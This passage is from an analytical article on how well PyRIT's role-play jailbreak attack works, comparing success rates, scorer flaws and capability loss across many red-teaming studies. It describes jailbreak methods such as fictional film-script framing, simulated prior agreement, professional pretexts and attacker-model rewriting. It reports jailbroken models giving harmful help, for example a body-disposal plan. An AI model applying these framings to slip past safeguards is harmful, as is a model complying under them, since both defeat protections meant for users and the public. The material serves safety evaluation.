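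Equal numbers of runs can also require different amounts of computation. A role-play run without retries needs one rewrite, one answer and usually one score. A TAP run may need many of each, so 84 runs weighted towards TAP could require more computation than 84 weighted towards role play. The rule doesn't account for this because it uses only success rates.

In exchange, the adaptive scan tries fewer techniques on each objective. If three techniques fail, the objective counts as a failure for the attacker, even if one of the other seven would have worked. The scan also makes techniques harder to compare, because a technique that runs second is tried only on objectives where the first failed. It is a good way to find some weakness with few attempts, but a tester who wants to know whether role play works better than context compliance should run both on every objective.

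## How often role play succeeds, and what counts as success

The success rate can vary a great deal depending on which scorer the tester chooses. Some scorers count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success, others count replies on a harmful subject such as violence, and the strictest count only replies that give real help with the objective. According to Lopez Munoz and colleagues, PyRIT's scorers can check for refusals, sort replies into categories of harm or judge whether an attack has worked.

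In an example from Microsoft's documentation for the first version of the attack, a content filter gave the target's replies to two film-script prompts the same violence score, 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. One reply was a detailed plan for disposing of a body, and the other was the overview of explosives with a promise to leave out technical detail. The filter rates how violent a text is, not how useful it would be to a criminal. It also gave the first reply 0.57 for self-harm, although the scene didn't involve any.

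Refusal scorers also mistakenly count evasive answers and answers to the wrong question as successes, so the bank-robbery plan that PyRIT obtained when it asked about lock picking would probably have passed. They can also count real help as a refusal. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) describes a manual check of confirmed jailbreaks of Anthropic's Fable 5.1. About a fifth of the replies opened with refusing, defensive or educational language, but most of these then supplied what the attacker wanted. A scorer that checks only the opening would count them as failures.

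*AMT-X* (2026), a study of a multi-turn attack, reports 41 successes in one set of 42 runs, but only 33 meet the stricter standard of full success. For GPT-5.2, six of seven runs succeeded, four of them fully.

The success rate also depends on whether one counts attempts or scenarios. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives one rate for single attempts and another for scenarios in which at least one attempt worked. In cybersecurity and several other areas, single attempts rarely succeeded, but a persistent automated search found one that worked in most scenarios.

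### PyRIT's own test on GPT-4o

The most direct evidence about PyRIT's role-play attack is a small run in Microsoft's June 2026 documentation. The target was a GPT-4o deployment whose name suggests that its content filter was off. PyRIT used its adaptive scan, which chooses techniques based on their track record, on four objectives about hate and three about violence. The first technique failed on every objective, so PyRIT tried both techniques on all seven.

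| | Hate | Violence | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain request (baseline) | 1 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 7 |
| Context compliance | 1 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 7 |
| Role play | 2 of 4 | 3 of 3 | 5 of 7 |

With role play, GPT-4o answered five of the six objectives it had refused at baseline. But it refused the role-play version of the one objective it had answered at baseline, a request for a story about ethnic prejudice. The rewrite may have made a fairly mild request sound worse, or the refusal may have been chance. Context compliance succeeded only on this objective, which GPT-4o had already answered without it.

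Seven objectives are very few. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard range of uncertainty for a proportion, runs from about 36% to 92% for role play. The comparison with the baseline depends on the six objectives where the two results differed, five in favour of role play and one against. If the framing made no difference, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would have a probability of

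2 × (1 + 6) / 2⁶ = 14/64 ≈ 22%.

The scorer adds more uncertainty. It counted any non-refusal as a success, and Microsoft puts its accuracy at 89%. If that figure holds here, about two of the 21 replies (seven at baseline and 14 under attack) are mislabeled. The scorer also ran on the same GPT-4o deployment as the target, so GPT-4o was grading its own replies.

All four hate objectives already ask for a story or narrative, so a fictional frame changes them less than it would change a request for instructions. The three violence objectives ask for guides, plans and strategies, so they test the technique better. Role play succeeded on all three, but success with this scorer means only that GPT-4o didn't refuse.

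PyRIT's printout gives the overall success rate as 46%, which matches none of the figures above. PyRIT stores a row for every attempt and another row that summarises each objective, and the printout counts both kinds along with the baseline:

(1 + 6 + 6) / (7 + 14 + 7) = 13/28 ≈ 46%.

The terms are, in order, the baseline, the attempts and the summaries. Excluding the baseline and the double counting, the attacks succeeded in 6 of 14 attempts (43%) and on 6 of 7 objectives (86%).

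A wider run in the same documentation, covering 21 objectives from seven categories and again using GPT-4o, was less successful. The printed totals imply that the attacks succeeded on six objectives, compared with three for the plain requests. PyRIT apparently made exactly two attempts on each objective where it failed, although the limit was three, so it seems to have had only two techniques available, probably the default pair of role play and many-shot. If so, role play failed on all 15 of those objectives, and its success rate was at most 6 of 21, or 29%. The choice of objectives probably explains much of the 71% success rate in the smaller run.

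### Fixed templates and fresh rewrites on newer models

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its results are weak evidence about current models. Franco's study, from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, is far larger and tested three of Anthropic's recent models: Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. It used 7,826 harmful objectives in ten categories. A first scorer flagged possible successes during the attacks, and a panel of five models from different companies then judged them. A reply counted as a success only if at least four panel models rated it harmful, which is a much stricter test than whether the target refused.

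| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |
| One-shot persuasive rewriting | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Repeated refinement (PAIR) | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not run |
| Tree search (TAP) | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

These rates are per attempt, but a tree search counts as one attempt even though it may send many prompts. The PAIR runs covered only 38 of the 55 subcategories for Opus 4.8 and 27 for Fable 5, so that row is a rough guide.

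The fixed templates included a role-play prompt in the style of DAN, along with Base64, ciphers and three other devices. Franco gives one pooled rate for the six, so the role-play template may have done better than the average. It can't have done much better. Each template ran once on every objective, and the six together produced 80 successes against Opus 4.8 and 17 against Fable 5. Even if the role-play template accounted for all of them, its rates would be only

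80/7,826 ≈ 1.0% and 17/7,826 ≈ 0.2%.

In persuasive rewriting, known as PAP (Persuasive Adversarial Prompts), an attacker model rewrites each objective once, using a technique such as an appeal to authority, a hypothetical or role play. It receives no reply from the target.

PyRIT's role-play attack is closer to PAP than to the fixed templates, because its attacker model also writes a new request for each objective without learning from refusals.

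PAP only partly matches RolePlayAttack, because PyRIT's opening message and simulated reply are fixed texts. Microsoft has published them, so developers could train a model to recognise them, which would lower the success rate. But the simulated reply could raise the rate, because it makes the model appear to have already agreed, which PAP does not do. Franco did not test RolePlayAttack, so the PAP figures suggest only a plausible range for its success rate on these models.

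Persuasion worked about 18 times as often on Fable 5.1 as on its predecessor, Fable 5. Fable 5 returned empty replies more often, but the gap remains when those are excluded. Among attempts that drew an answer, persuasion succeeded 3.07% of the time on Opus 4.8, 0.69% on Fable 5 and 9.50% on Fable 5.1. A tester can't assume that a newer version resists framing as well as the old one did.

Franco found Fable 5.1 weakest when a request came with a plausible professional purpose, such as a novelist writing a violent scene. PyRIT's screenwriter is a similar character. With persuasion and tree search combined, 27.6% of attempts to get violent or gory material from Fable 5.1 succeeded.

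Part of the increase may come from a change in the attacker model. Franco used an uncensored version of Qwen3-32B against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, but a newer Qwen model against Fable 5.1. A better attacker should also have helped tree search, but the increase there was much smaller, so Franco trusts the direction of the change more than its size. Any comparison of PyRIT results from two dates would have the same problem if the tester changed the attacker model in between.

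The judging rule also has a large effect on the measured success rate. The panel confirmed 55% of the persuasion successes that the first scorer had flagged for Opus 4.8, 54% for Fable 5 and 72% for Fable 5.1. With the first scorer alone, the success rates would have been about 5.4%, 0.8% and 10.6%. The judges disagreed widely. Across all attacks, Gemini 3.8 Flash rated 20.0% of the flagged replies as harmful, while GPT-6 Astra Pro rated 66.5% as harmful.

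Requiring four votes removes many false successes, but it can't recover harmful replies that the first scorer missed. Nobody has checked a large sample of the confirmed replies by hand. Fable 5 was the most robust of the three models under every voting rule, while the ranking of the other two depended on how many votes Franco required.

### Higher rates elsewhere

Other studies report much higher success rates for fictional framing, but the attacker, the target and the scoring affect those rates as much as the fiction does. In *Jailbreak Mimicry*, Ntais (2025) trained a small model, Mistral-7B, to turn harmful requests into stories, game designs and research tasks. The training data paired 529 requests with rewrites that had worked. Ntais then tested one new rewrite for each of 200 AdvBench requests that were not in the training data. The same 200 rewrites succeeded on 81.0% of the requests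 against GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, 79.5% against Llama 3, 66.5% against GPT-4 and 33.0% against Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The comparison conditions are more relevant to PyRIT. On GPT-OSS-20B, direct requests succeeded 1.5% of the time. When Ntais merely instructed another model, Llama-3-8B, to reframe the requests, the rate was 12.0%. PyRIT also instructs its attacker model without training it, so 12.0% may be the better guide, although PyRIT adds detailed instructions and a simulated reply. The trained attacker also had an advantage on GPT-OSS-20B, because Ntais had tested the training examples against that model.

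Llama 3 ran with a filter that replaced some harmful answers with refusals at the end of generation. Ntais counted those cases as successes because an attacker might read the text as the model produced it. This scoring was generous, since a user of a finished product might never see the text.

In *Mind the Gap*, Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues (2025) found a lower success rate on the same model with a stricter scorer. They took 38 objectives that GPT-OSS-20B refused when asked directly and let an attacker model refine its prompts over four rounds. Only replies with the highest harm score, 10, counted as successes. The attack succeeded on 15 objectives (39%), and nine of the 15 successful prompts used role play.

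This shows that role play was common among the prompts that worked, but it does not give a success rate, which would also require the number of role-play prompts that failed. The attacker model also received the target's replies, which PyRIT's role-play attack does not allow, and the researchers had set the target to low reasoning effort.

The researchers also inserted the 15 successful prompts into the work of an AI agent built on the same model. When added as messages from a human, the prompts succeeded about 57% of the time on average, though the rate varied greatly with the agent's task. A role-play prompt that works on a model alone may therefore fail in a product built on that model.

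In *JailNewsBench*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) tested requests for fake news in 22 languages. Their role-play attack adds one sentence before the request to give the model a persona, such as a political agitator. It uses no scene or attacker model. They counted any fluent reply that wasn't a refusal as a success. They also scored the harmfulness of each successful reply from 0 to 4, averaged over eight measures.

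| Target | Success, original request | Success, role play | Harm score, original request | Harm score, role play |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 51.2% | 76.2% | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 49.8% | 79.8% | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Claude 4 | 47.3% | 76.9% | 2.7 | 2.7 |

Role play raised the share of requests that the models answered by 25 to 30 percentage points but hardly changed how harmful each answer was. The success rates were high in large part because the models answered about half of the requests without any attack. On GPT-5, Kaneko and colleagues got almost the same success rate as with role play, 76.0%, by placing unrelated news articles before the request, so much of role play's effect may come from adding almost any text.

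*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) reports that its automated attacks succeeded in 100% of cases with a role-play wrapper around the prompt and in 80% without one. Given that baseline, the role play can account for at most 20 percentage points of the success rate.

No independent group appears to have published a test of RolePlayAttack on a model released in 2026. *AJAR* (2026) compares another toolkit with PyRIT, but only on Crescendo, a multi-turn attack, where PyRIT succeeded on 87.5% of 200 objectives. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) examines how well PyRIT supports testing AI agents for problems such as tool misuse and memory poisoning.

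### The quality of the answers

A model that agrees to help may still give a poor answer. Researchers call the loss of ability under attack the *jailbreak tax*. If a model answers a share *a* of test questions correctly under normal conditions and a share *b* under a jailbreak, the relative loss is

(*a* − *b*) / *a*.

A model that falls from 80% to 72% has lost 10% of its performance.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss for 28 jailbreaks on five sets of biology and science questions. The questions were harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones, so the researchers could grade the answers. Haiku 4.5, the weakest Claude model in the study, lost an average of 33.1%. Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when it could reason at length.

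Most of the jailbreaks used ciphers, which weaker models struggled to decode. Jailbreaks that relied on role play or injected instructions reduced performance much less, with losses below 10% for every model stronger than Haiku 4.5. Performance fell more on questions that needed more reasoning than on questions of recall. A fictional frame alone is therefore unlikely to make a capable target's answers much worse.

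But all 28 jailbreaks were fixed templates that left the question intact, whereas PyRIT's attacker model rewrites it. A 2025 study by Nikolić and colleagues, cited by Zhu and colleagues, found losses of over 90% for some attacks that use a language model to rephrase the request, such as PAIR and TAP. Those results come from older models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku.

A more capable target may not remove this kind of loss. In the lock-picking example, it would probably have planned a better robbery but still not explained how to pick the lock. PyRIT rewrites an objective only once per attempt, so it may distort requests less than PAIR or TAP does. A tester could check this by sending harmless questions with known answers through the role-play attack and comparing the scores with those for the same questions asked directly.
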